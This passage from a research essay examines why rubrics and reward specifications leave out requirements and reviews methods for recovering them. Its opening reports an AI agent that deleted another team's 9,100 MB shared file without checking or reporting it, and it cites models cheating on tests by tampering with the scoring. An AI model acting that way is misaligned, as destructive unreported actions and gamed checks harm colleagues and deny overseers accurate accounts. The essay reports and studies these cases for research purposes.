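In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Most people would check before deleting a colleague's file, even without being told to.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, and missing rules can't explain that difference. Some models may be better at working out what the user would object to, or more inclined to avoid it. The overall scores can't separate these explanations because Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scoring and careless shortcuts like the deleted file.

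The order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Neither point is enough to explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%.

The comparison means that nobody can predict from the prompt alone how much harm an omission will do. A developer who tests a prompt only with GPT-6.2 Astra could leave out an obvious prohibition for months without trouble, and discover the gap only after switching to another model. The comparison keeps the wording the same, so it doesn't test whether wording matters. Kouremetis changed the wording and found that it mattered a great deal.

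## Do experts leave out more than novices or language models do?

If expertise makes people leave things out, less expert authors should leave out a smaller share of what they know. The closest tests compare experts' rubrics with those written by language models or laypeople. Experts' rubrics do better than models', while laypeople mostly ask for different things. These results count against the simplest version of the claim, that experts write worse specifications than other authors. But the studies compare only the finished rubrics, so they can't show how much each author knew but left out.

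### Who remembers to penalise faults?

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted HealthBench's physician-written criteria in the same way as the model-written ones they used for training.

| Share of weight | What an answer should contain | Faults to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (HealthBench) | 76.1% | 22.5% |
| Language models (RubricHub) | 90.2% | 8.6% |

Physicians' rubrics gave faults in an answer more than twice as large a share of the weight as models' rubrics did. If rubrics neglected faults because experienced doctors no longer think to say that medical advice should be true and to the point, physicians should have neglected them more than models, which have no clinical experience. Both physicians and models still put most of the weight on what an answer should contain, so the cause probably isn't specific to experts.

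The comparison is loose, though. HealthBench lets physicians deduct points, while every criterion in the generated rubrics had a positive weight. A rubric that only awards points can still reward an answer for avoiding a fault, but it does little to prompt its writer to think of faults. The two collections also cover different questions, and a language model did the sorting. The models aren't novices either, because they were trained on far more medical text than any beginner has read.

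The instructions for writing a rubric may matter more than who writes it. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-14B, to write both rewards and penalties for HealthBench questions. In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physician's rubric has 14 criteria and gives penalties 50 of its 125 points (40%). The model's rubric gives them 17 of its 34 points (50%).

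All five penalties in the model's rubric take points off for good behaviour, though the rubric would look balanced to someone who only counted them. One takes off 5 points if an answer "avoids suggesting any home management". A perfect answer would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. This kind of mistake may explain why answers written by physicians averaged −0.035 on the model's rubrics and 0.366 on the physicians' own, where 1 means every available point.

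The order of work also affects the balance between rewards and penalties. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote the rewards before seeing the answers they would grade, then added penalties for the errors they found. One question was what Iraqis call the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar notes. The rubric began with five rewards worth 37 points. After seeing one model's answer, they added six penalties worth 26 points, including one for giving the 25,000 note the nickname of 250 dinars. Penalties went from none to 41% of the points, although nobody's expertise had changed. Any Iraqi could have ruled out that nickname beforehand, but had no reason to think of it.

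HealthBench's physicians may have had similar help. The rubric for the woman in labour penalises advice to boil eucalyptus or neem for steam inhalation. Few people would think to forbid this unless they had read an answer that recommended it.

### What models miss when experts set the standard

Several studies treat an expert's rubric as the standard and measure how much of it a model reproduces. Dhole and Agichtein found that Qwen3-14B missed 56.4% of physicians' criteria when given only the question and 41.2% when also given physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions.

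Those figures probably exaggerate the gap. A criterion counted as missed if nothing in the generated rubric reached a similarity of 0.2 with it. Average word overlap between the two sets of rubrics was also about 0.2, while a language model that compared their meaning gave an average of 0.52. Many of the "missed" criteria may therefore have been present in other words.

In the labour example, the physician's and the model's rubrics both cover urgent transfer and the main danger signs. Only the physician's includes what to do in particular emergencies, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, or massaging the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after the birth. Surgeons and finished models both tend to neglect conditional requirements like these.

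A count like this can't show what the physician forgot. If the model adds a sensible criterion that the physician overlooked, Dhole and Agichtein's method classes it as a hallucination, along with the useless ones. The method put 55.7% of the model's criteria in that class. The surgeons' list of colonoscopy steps had the same weakness.

Asking a second expert to check the rubric doesn't reliably catch omissions either. For *PRBench*, by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote questions and rubrics, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. These reviewers marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", which tests whether the listed criteria are sound but not whether any are missing. Two lawyers who take the same thing for granted could agree on every criterion in a rubric that leaves it out.

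The 0.366 above means that physicians' answers earned little more than a third of the points on physicians' rubrics, which suggests that physicians leave out a lot when they answer questions. However, a small language model did the grading, and doctors may keep their answers short on purpose. Still, the result resembles the one for surgeons, who mentioned far more under structured questioning than while teaching. Writing criteria may likewise draw out knowledge that doctors wouldn't put into an answer.

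*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics by whether they helped a judge choose the better of two answers. Human annotators wrote their rubrics from the instruction, without seeing the answers. Seven language models then judged 1,147 pairs, using either the human rubrics or rubrics they had written themselves.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
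| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

With only two human criteria per question, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, where guessing would give 50%. That was well above what any of the seven models reached with its own full rubric. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer with a made-up rate of 3%.

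The difference was greatest on safety questions, where judges using model-generated rubrics mostly scored below 40% and those using human rubrics scored around 90%. The people who wrote rubrics had specified when a model should refuse. So at least here, language models were worse than people at stating prohibitions that a sensible person takes for granted.

GPT-4o-mini scored no higher with 32 sampled rubrics (46.8%) than with four (48.0%). If each rubric had omitted different criteria, adding rubrics should have improved coverage, as adding surgeons does when each forgets different steps. The rubrics may have shared the same omissions, or irrelevant criteria may have offset the gains from better coverage. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which rubrics from one model were consistent with each other but differed considerably from other models' rubrics. A rubric from a second model might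 therefore fill more gaps than another rubric from the first.

Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs of answers, and in many the worse answer was longer, neater or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. They call their annotators experts but didn't compare them with less expert people. Most of the questions involved general chat, coding or science. Noticing that a calculation lacks an interest rate takes attention more than professional training.

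### Agreement about bad answers, not better ones

The result of comparing rubrics line by line depends on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) instead changed an answer to suit one rubric and measured how its score changed on another. They used 105 HealthBench questions, answers from GPT-5.6-Terra, the physicians' rubrics, and rubrics from three models. GPT-5.6-Terra edited each answer as little as possible so that it met, or violated, every criterion in one of the rubrics.

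For an edit meant to improve the answer, the measure is

(net number of the other rubric's criteria newly met) ÷ (number that the original answer failed).

If an answer fails five of a physician's criteria before an edit and four after it, the transfer is 1/5, or 20%. For an edit meant to make the answer worse, the measure is the share of previously met criteria that the answer now fails.

| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
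|---|---|
| Meet every generated criterion | 11% of unmet physician criteria gained with Opus-5's rubrics; no reliable gain with the other two models' |
| Meet every physician criterion | Reliable gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |
| Break every generated criterion | 55–70% of met physician criteria lost |
| Break every physician criterion | 40–65% of met generated criteria lost |

Physicians and models therefore agree fairly well about what would make an answer worse, but hardly at all about what would improve it. When the researchers edited answers for one generated criterion at a time, the edits had no effect on the physician's rubric for 82–87% of the criteria that the answer hadn't met, compared with 47–57% of those it had. This may be partly because GPT-5.6-Terra's answers already did most of what any rubric author would ask for, so the unmet criteria were mainly ones that only one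 author would include.

Training a good model on generated rubrics may therefore do little to improve its answers by physicians' standards, even though the two sets of scores correlate moderately.

The comparison by Skalnes and colleagues doesn't show whether physicians' or models' rubrics have worse gaps, because gains on either kind of rubric fail to transfer to the other. An improvement that every physician forgot to list would earn nothing on a physician's rubric, however much it helped the patient. The study also compared physicians only with models. Two physicians' rubrics might agree just as little about how to improve a good answer, and then the disagreement would not be due to the difference between experts and models.

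### Dietitians, teachers and the people they help

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest comparison between experts and laypeople. The study recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, five people who had seen a dietitian or nutritionist, and five who had received help with their studies. Everyone wrote criteria for three prompts in their field, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three models' answers. Five language models did the same.

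The experts added a lot that the prompt didn't mention. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A layperson asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. GPT-4o generated a criterion requiring "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which a verifier could hardly apply without knowing how much sugar is too much. The experts often wrote their specialist criteria before seeing any answers, so in this respect they were stating their knowledge.

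The laypeople asked for other things. One wanted an answer about diet and Crohn's disease to start by explaining what the disease is, and another wanted a few sentences of introduction before the quadratic formula. They also cared more than the experts did about plain language and layout. These look like things an expert with a blind spot would leave out, since a dietitian may forget that a patient needs to be told what Crohn's disease is. But the experts hadn't forgotten the reader altogether, because the teachers asked for manageable steps and questions to check understanding, and the dietitians wanted the model to ask about the person's history and preferences.

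Szymanski and colleagues sorted criteria into themes and didn't count omissions against a common list. They also didn't ask whether a dietitian who left out a definition had forgotten it, thought it unnecessary or assumed the patient already knew it. A person who wants dietary advice for their own Crohn's disease may well know what it is. The study, which had ten experts and ten laypeople, supports the idea that the two groups leave out different things, but not that either group leaves out more.

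### Knowing the subject and knowing the reader

Writing a specification takes at least two kinds of expertise: knowledge of the subject and knowledge of how models behave. A physician knows which symptoms are dangerous but may not know that a model will pad its answers to earn points. An engineer who has seen this may add a penalty for padding but leave out the symptoms. Counting only one of them as the expert overlooks what the other leaves out. None of Szymanski's dietitians and teachers had written criteria for a language model before, so they were experts on the subject but beginners at writing for a model.

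Early work on prompts concerned people without expertise in AI. In 2023, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched such people try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its prompt. The participants carried over expectations from instructing other people, and they drew general conclusions from too few attempts. The study is mainly of historical interest because today's models follow instructions far better. But it found that people misjudged the chatbot even though they had no AI expertise that could have caused the mistake.

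Teachers can offset the blind spots that come with knowing a subject by learning about students, as Grossman's trained English teachers did. Physicians who have read hundreds of language models' answers might similarly write rubrics with fewer gaps, but the studies above don't show whether they do. Familiarity with models' failures also complicates the earlier comparison, because a language model might be expected to know how language models fail, though the models that wrote RubricHub's rubrics gave faults very little weight.

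Models also have trouble judging what someone else knows. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Xiao Zhang (2026) had models play characters who couldn't hear or understand something said in front of them. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who speaks no Spanish what the mechanics said. Zhang paired each scene with a version that had a different hidden fact, then subtracted mentions of that other fact to remove lucky guesses.

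Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters revealed speech they couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above guessing. Most of these models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. Rearranging how the prompt listed the facts of the scene shouldn't matter, but that change alone raised one model's rate from 0 to 62 points.

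So something like the curse of knowledge can occur without professional training. The resemblance is only partial, because the characters said too much and an expert author says too little. The models could also identify the limits of the character's knowledge but didn't keep to them, whereas teachers and manual writers typically misjudge where the reader's knowledge ends.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of advice on quitting smoking, found omissions closer to the expert's mistake. Five of six models gave fewer key facts to users who described themselves as experts than to self-described novices, perhaps because experts would be expected to know the basics already. But the invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so their claimed expertise may not explain the difference.

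### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would start with one narrow task, such as answering parents whose child has a fever. Training needs thousands of questions, and no specialist will write a rubric for each, but with a narrow task each author could write one rubric that applies to every question. The questions would vary the child's age, symptoms and distance from a hospital, so that requirements that apply only in some cases would matter.

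The rubric writers would range from new medical students to experienced paediatricians. Half of those at each level would have read models' answers to other medical questions, to separate knowledge of medicine from knowledge of the reader. Everyone would have the same amount of time and the same form, with room for penalties, and nobody would see answers to the task itself. Several language models would write rubrics under the same conditions.

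A panel that didn't know who wrote each rubric would then build a master list. The panel would need parents and people who study model failures as well as paediatricians, because specialists alone might share a blind spot. It would also use transcripts of parents using real answers, so the list could include items missing from every rubric.

Next, the researchers would have to find out what each author knew. Showing people an item and asking whether they knew it invites hindsight, so short cases would work better. An author who sends a feverish six-week-old to hospital in a practice case knows that age matters, whether or not their rubric mentions it. The measure is then

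omission rate = (items the author knew but didn't write) ÷ (items the author knew).

Suppose a paediatrician knows 90 items and writes 54, while a student knows 50 and writes 35. The paediatrician has omitted 40% of what they knew and the student 30%, so the paediatrician has the bigger blind spot. But the paediatrician's rubric is still better, because it has 19 more items. The studies of finished rubrics would show that the paediatrician's rubric is better, but not that the paediatrician left out a larger share of what they knew.

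Finally, the researchers would train copies of the same model on each rubric, several times per rubric, with a strong verifier to limit mistaken credit. Independent judges would score every trained model on every item in the master list. Most items would appear in some rubrics and not in others, so the researchers could compare scores on the same item when an author included it and when an author left it out. Comparing scores on the same item matters because some items, such as recognising an emergency, are hard for a small model whatever the rubric contains.

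Another group of models would train on rubrics with the same number of items deleted at random. If the experts' omissions did no more damage than the random deletions, the number of missing items would matter, but not which ones were missing. If they did more damage, experts would be leaving out items that matter more than average, as expected if people omit rules whose importance seems too obvious to mention.

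If expert blind spots cause the failures, the omission rate should rise with medical expertise, and the trained models should get worse mainly on the omitted items. If students, paediatricians and language models all omitted about the same share of items, the models could still get worse mainly on those items, but the cause would be a habit common to all rubric writers. If quality fell just as much on items that the rubrics did include, the verifier or the way the points are added up would be a more likely cause.

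## Which methods recover what experts leave out?

Someone writing a specification can try to fill its gaps without knowing whether experts leave bigger gaps than other people do. They might recover the missing knowledge by asking the expert better questions, watching the expert work, seeing the system fail, bringing in other authors, or having the system ask questions. Most studies of these methods are small, and a method that recovers a forgotten step may not recover a rule that nobody has ever broken.

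### Questioning the expert

The surgeons in the airway study stated more in response to structured questions than they had while teaching, but a longer list is useful only if learners do better with it. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, tested this with the same operation. They interviewed six trauma surgeons about the steps, the decisions and the conditions for choosing each alternative, then turned the answers into a lecture, a script for the instructor and a practice aid. Of 26 medical students and junior surgeons, 12 learned from these materials and 14 from the usual lecture, demonstration and guided practice. Five surgeons then scored the trainees as they operated on a model, without knowing who was in which group. On a 17-step checklist worth 19 points, trainees who used the new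 materials averaged 17.75 and those taught the usual way averaged 15.14, a difference of about one standard deviation.

It is hard to tell how much of that difference came from recovered knowledge. Each group had its own instructor, and one of the interviewed surgeons taught the new curriculum. Campbell and colleagues matched the instructors on experience and teaching evaluations, but any remaining difference between them would look like an effect of the curriculum. The scoring checklist also appears to come from the same interviews as the practice aid, so the new group may have rehearsed with something close to the marking scheme. The groups did not differ reliably on a written test of the actions and decisions.

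The checklist also consists almost entirely of actions, such as making a vertical incision of 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres, although surgeons tend to leave out the decisions. The trainees' confidence ratings are more informative about decisions. The groups differed most in their confidence at recognising when not to operate, which averaged 9.0 out of 10 in the new group and 5.1 in the other. They were about equally confident that they could find the anatomical landmarks (8.8 and 8.9). That pattern would make sense if the interviews mainly recovered conditions. But trainees can be confident without being skilled, and the table of ratings lists groups of 10 and 21 people, which don't match the 12 and 14 in the trial.

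Other trials suggest the benefit is real, at least for some learners. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) combined randomised trials covering several operations. Surgical trainees who learned from materials based on cognitive task analysis scored about two standard deviations higher on technical performance than those with conventional training. The two trials that enrolled only medical students found no such benefit. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use an expert's decisions.

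Many of the new courses also came in a more attractive format. In one trial, the comparison group read a technical manual while the others used an interactive website. But a trial that taught the same kind of content through a study day or a multimedia tool found no difference between the two, so the format may not matter much.

Questioning can't recover what an expert is unable to put into words. The airway surgeons never stated a third of the items, and they may have been unable to state some of those even if asked. Questioning also depends on the interviewer knowing what to ask. Cognitive task analysis is designed to find out what a skilled person does, so an interviewer who uses it to write a prompt might never ask whether the prompt's reader could invent evidence in a murder case.

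### Watching experts work

Experts who can't describe a skill still show it in their work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares what experts say with what a model can infer from what they do, using records of online mathematics lessons for children in the first to fifth grades. Each record ended with a child's mistake and came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and produced a three-step framework: work out the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

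Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these records and told it to extract the experts' thinking process. GPT-4o then replied to mistakes in other lessons, using the rules it had inferred, the interview framework or other guidance. Scores were averages of ratings for usefulness, caring and sounding human, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Guidance for GPT-4o | Gain over no guidance |
|---|---|
| Framework from expert interviews | 0.470 |
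| Rules GPT-4o wrote without seeing any lessons | 0.432 |
| Rules inferred from lessons, limited to three steps | 0.623 |
| Rules inferred from lessons, with no limit | 0.716 |

Interviewing experts improved a prompt, but no more than asking GPT-4o to write the rules unaided. The rules inferred from experts' replies scored 0.246 points higher than the interview framework.

These rules also helped people. Cho and colleagues recruited adults who had never tutored mathematics, about 90 for each kind of guidance, and scored their replies for usefulness and caring. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview framework narrowed the gap to 0.43 points, and the inferred rules raised scores by a further 0.517, which put the novices level with the experts.

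The inferred rules' advantage over the interviews was mostly in caring, and usefulness didn't differ reliably for either GPT-4o or the novices. The interview framework lists encouraging the student as only one of ten possible strategies, while two of the eight steps in the inferred rules are encouragement. The tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort and ends with praise, which a novice can easily do.

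Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. But the tutors had mentioned encouragement, so they could evidently put it into words. GPT-4o's replies based on a college's general web page about positive ways to correct students even scored about as well overall, though they were less useful. The problem seems to have been emphasis, as when a rubric includes the right criterion but gives it too little weight. The interview framework's format may also have hidden the role of encouragement, because the rules limited to three steps had no step for it either and didn't reliably beat the framework.

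GPT-4o also did the scoring. Its overall ratings agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (a rank correlation of 0.71), but its usefulness ratings agreed less well (0.54). Models from two other companies gave similar results. Still, the replies GPT-4o wrote from its inferred rules scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies, even though the rules were supposed to capture how the experts reply. The rules may have made GPT-4o more consistent than the tutors, or the scoring may reward warmth more than experts would.

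A record of behaviour covers only the situations that came up. If none of the lessons includes a child who is upset about something at home, nobody can infer from them how an expert would respond. Prohibitions that everyone obeys are even harder to find this way. If neither the novices nor the experts ever insult a child, comparing their replies does not reveal the rule against insults.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

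A designer's written reward also says something about the designer. In inverse reward design, the robot doesn't take the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it ask which true objectives could have led a competent designer to write that reward for the setting they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces there)

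A larger *β* means more trust in the designer's skill. Combining this with a prior belief about what people want gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never imagines lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. The setting she had in mind contained no lava, so she would have written the same reward whether she hated lava or loved it. The robot should therefore stay uncertain about how she feels about lava.

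Uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot. Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, crossing lava is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10 points. The average is zero, so a robot that maximised the average would take any shortcut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add cautious planning, which makes the robot avoid places where the possible rewards differ widely. In their simulations, the robot went round the lava even when the designer had built no lava detector. However, a robot this cautious may also avoid harmless things that are new to it, such as a carpet.

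This works for things the designer never encountered, but it can backfire for things they took for granted. Suppose the designer has in mind a room with a vase, and the reward they write sends the robot straight through it. Under the formula, a designer who valued the vase would probably not have written that reward, so the robot infers that the vase doesn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". The robot would similarly misread a designer who thought the vase too obvious to mention.

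Mechergui and Sreedharan doubt that there is always a single true reward to recover, so their algorithm infers the behaviour the designer expected, which here would be walking round the vase. But the version they tested would also miss the vase, because it assumes that designers correctly predict which behaviour their reward favours.

### Watching the system fail

People can often recognise bad behaviour they would never have thought to forbid. Writers who learned how their readers had done could add the missing details. Similarly, a designer who sees a car crash can add a penalty, but it is hard to find such failures before the car is on the road.

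He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use inverse reward design to choose the road layouts on which a designer tests a reward. After each version, the program picks the layout that would most reduce its uncertainty about what the designer wants. The designer watches a simulated car drive there and revises the reward. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tried this with a car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. After four rounds, their rewards led to fewer collisions and other violations on new layouts than rewards they had revised using random layouts or the most crowded ones.

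The most useful layouts often looked easy. On one road with only two other vehicles, the current reward led the car to crash. Other layouts produced near misses, which the experts rated as bad driving even though they broke none of the study's seven rules, so a checklist of violations would have missed them.

The layouts differed only in where the other vehicles and obstacles started, so no designer would see a child run into the road. He and Dragan acknowledge that the method works best when the test layouts cover everything the car will meet. That is hard to ensure, because whoever defines the layouts can have a blind spot too.

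The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gives designers another way to spot a bad reward, by comparing how the reward and a person rank the same examples of behaviour. Without ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ (all pairs).

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* illustrates the coefficient with a car that can drive safely, stay parked, crash, or drive safely 90% of the time and crash the other 10%. If safe driving earns 10 points, parking 0 and crashing −50, the risky car averages 4 points and ranks above the parked one. Most people would rank the parked car above the risky one, but their ranking would match the reward's on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

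Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task. They picked the better reward 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. But the ranking presented as an expert's was calculated from the task's own measure of success, so it couldn't have left out anything the way a real expert's might.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a real person's preferences and a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the weights of eight features to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who acted as the expert. Systems trained on the rewards of the six who saw the coefficient landed successfully 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard error for those five was also 20 points, which is what one would see if one person's reward nearly always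 worked and the other four nearly always failed. If one more person in that group had produced a reward that worked, the difference would have been considerably smaller.

The coefficient helped people use information they already had, since the group without it could also see how many points their reward gave each example, and so which pairs it ranked wrongly. It also can't add a missing feature, because Muslimani and colleagues assume that the eight features are sufficient. It is therefore better suited to fixing badly chosen weights, like those in the Hungry-Thirsty study, than omissions. If the coefficient stayed low whatever the weights, the designer might suspect a missing feature but would still have to work out which one. If every example left the vase intact, the coefficient would not show whether the reward penalized breaking it.

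In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model adds criteria to rubrics during training. For each question, it compares eight pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the model being trained and the other from an earlier version of that model. It lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria, usually about eight after removing duplicates.

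One example asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The difference becomes visible only when someone compares the two answers.

Training with the added criteria improved results by up to 8% over training with the original rubrics alone. People wrote the original rubrics, and experts wrote the ones for science questions, which averaged 18 criteria each. So even detailed human rubrics left out something useful. But the omissions may not be expert blind spots. Common themes among the new criteria were transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning, which aren't specialist knowledge, and nobody asked the rubric writers whether they had thought of them.

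Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. If the complete reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the gap between the training step the model takes and the step it should take is at most

*C* × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria),

where *C* depends on the model in training. A missing 10-point criterion therefore allows as much error as ten missing 1-point criteria. This is only an upper limit, so the actual damage can be much smaller, as it apparently was when researchers dropped criteria at random.

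The model that compares the answers is instructed to base every new criterion on something in one of the answers, not on its own knowledge. This probably prevents a lot of irrelevant criteria. But if none of the answers includes a question about a feverish baby's age, comparing them won't produce a criterion that requires one. The failure clauses in ProRubric don't have this limit, because a model wrote them from the question and the existing rubric.

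Other methods improve existing criteria. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses a model's answers to find loosely worded criteria. For instance, an answer might meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" by remarking that guidelines vary by region, when the author wanted the model to ask where the patient lives. The method can make the intended requirement explicit, but it deliberately keeps the rubric's original requirements, so it can't supply one that the author forgot. It could help an expert who names a step without saying how to do it.

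Fan and Yoon also pair each question with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60. They use these pairs for training, but rubric authors could also use them to look for conditional requirements. A paediatrician who has written criteria for a feverish six-year-old might remember the rule about young babies when the age changes to six weeks.

### Asking other authors

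A second author can notice what the first took for granted, unless they take it for granted too. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to get different perspectives from one language model. They have the model write a short rubric in each of five roles (user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist), then pool the criteria and remove exact duplicates.

One question is a request for an analysis of the investment strategies and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. When the model writes as a single general evaluator, its rubric gives points for covering all the companies. The pooled rubric instead gives points for admitting that this is impractical, as any financial analyst would know without being told, and for setting a narrower scope.

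Fu and colleagues also had the general evaluator write five rubrics and pooled them, to check whether the benefit came just from having more criteria. The table shows how often a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, picked the better answers with each kind of rubric on two tests.

| Source of the rubric | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Educator, the best single role | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| General evaluator, once | 40.3% | 40.9% |
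| General evaluator, five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| All five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

Each role alone did worse than the general evaluator on RewardBench-2, but the five together did much better, so the roles seem to have filled gaps in each other's rubrics. Repeating the general evaluator helped less, which fits the earlier finding that 32 rubrics from one model were no better than four. Training on the pooled rubrics also raised a model's score on a hard set of HealthBench questions from 25.6 to 32.1, compared with 28.7 for training on the general evaluator's rubrics.

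Some of the missing knowledge may have come from Fu and colleagues. They told each role what to care about. The educator's concerns, for example, included evidence, clarity and safety. A general evaluator given the same list of concerns might have closed part of the gap. The repeated rubrics don't test this possibility.

The five roles are also the same for every question, and Fu and colleagues concede that the set may leave out an important point of view. A question about labour at a rural health post, for example, might need a midwife who has worked without a surgeon nearby. The subject expert's role adapts to the question, but playing more roles won't help if the model doesn't know what such a midwife would know. Real people could supply that knowledge. The dietitians and their clients asked for different things because their experience differed.

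### Letting the system ask

A system can also ask the author about a gap when it reaches one. This has an advantage over trying to anticipate everything, because the question concerns an actual situation. An author who forgot to mention shared files can easily answer "May I delete this file, which another team opened yesterday?"

Asking is worthwhile when

(chance of guessing wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > (cost of asking).

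If there is a 2% chance that the file matters and replacing it would take ten hours, the expected loss is 12 minutes, far longer than it takes to answer the question. If the file would take five minutes to replace, the expected loss is six seconds and the agent should probably go ahead.

The robot in Mechergui and Sreedharan's grid worlds needed only a few questions, but its "user" was a table of correct answers. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) also covers cases where users and systems expect different things of a task, and it draws on research into how an assistant should query its user. Real users answer more slowly than a table, may become careless if an agent constantly interrupts them, and may be unable to answer some questions. OpenAI's researchers could choose the better of two backflips but might have struggled to say what made it better. Asking users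 to choose between concrete alternatives should therefore recover more than asking if they have other requirements.

The system also has to suspect that something is missing, because under the formula asking is never worthwhile if the system puts the chance of guessing wrong at zero. In the storage test, one agent deleted another team's file without checking, and in KWBench models often failed to recognise what kind of problem they faced. If neither the author nor the system notices an omission, the system won't ask about it. An author's answer also won't correct the author's own false belief about the specification, such as the belief that the boat game's score rewarded finishing the race.
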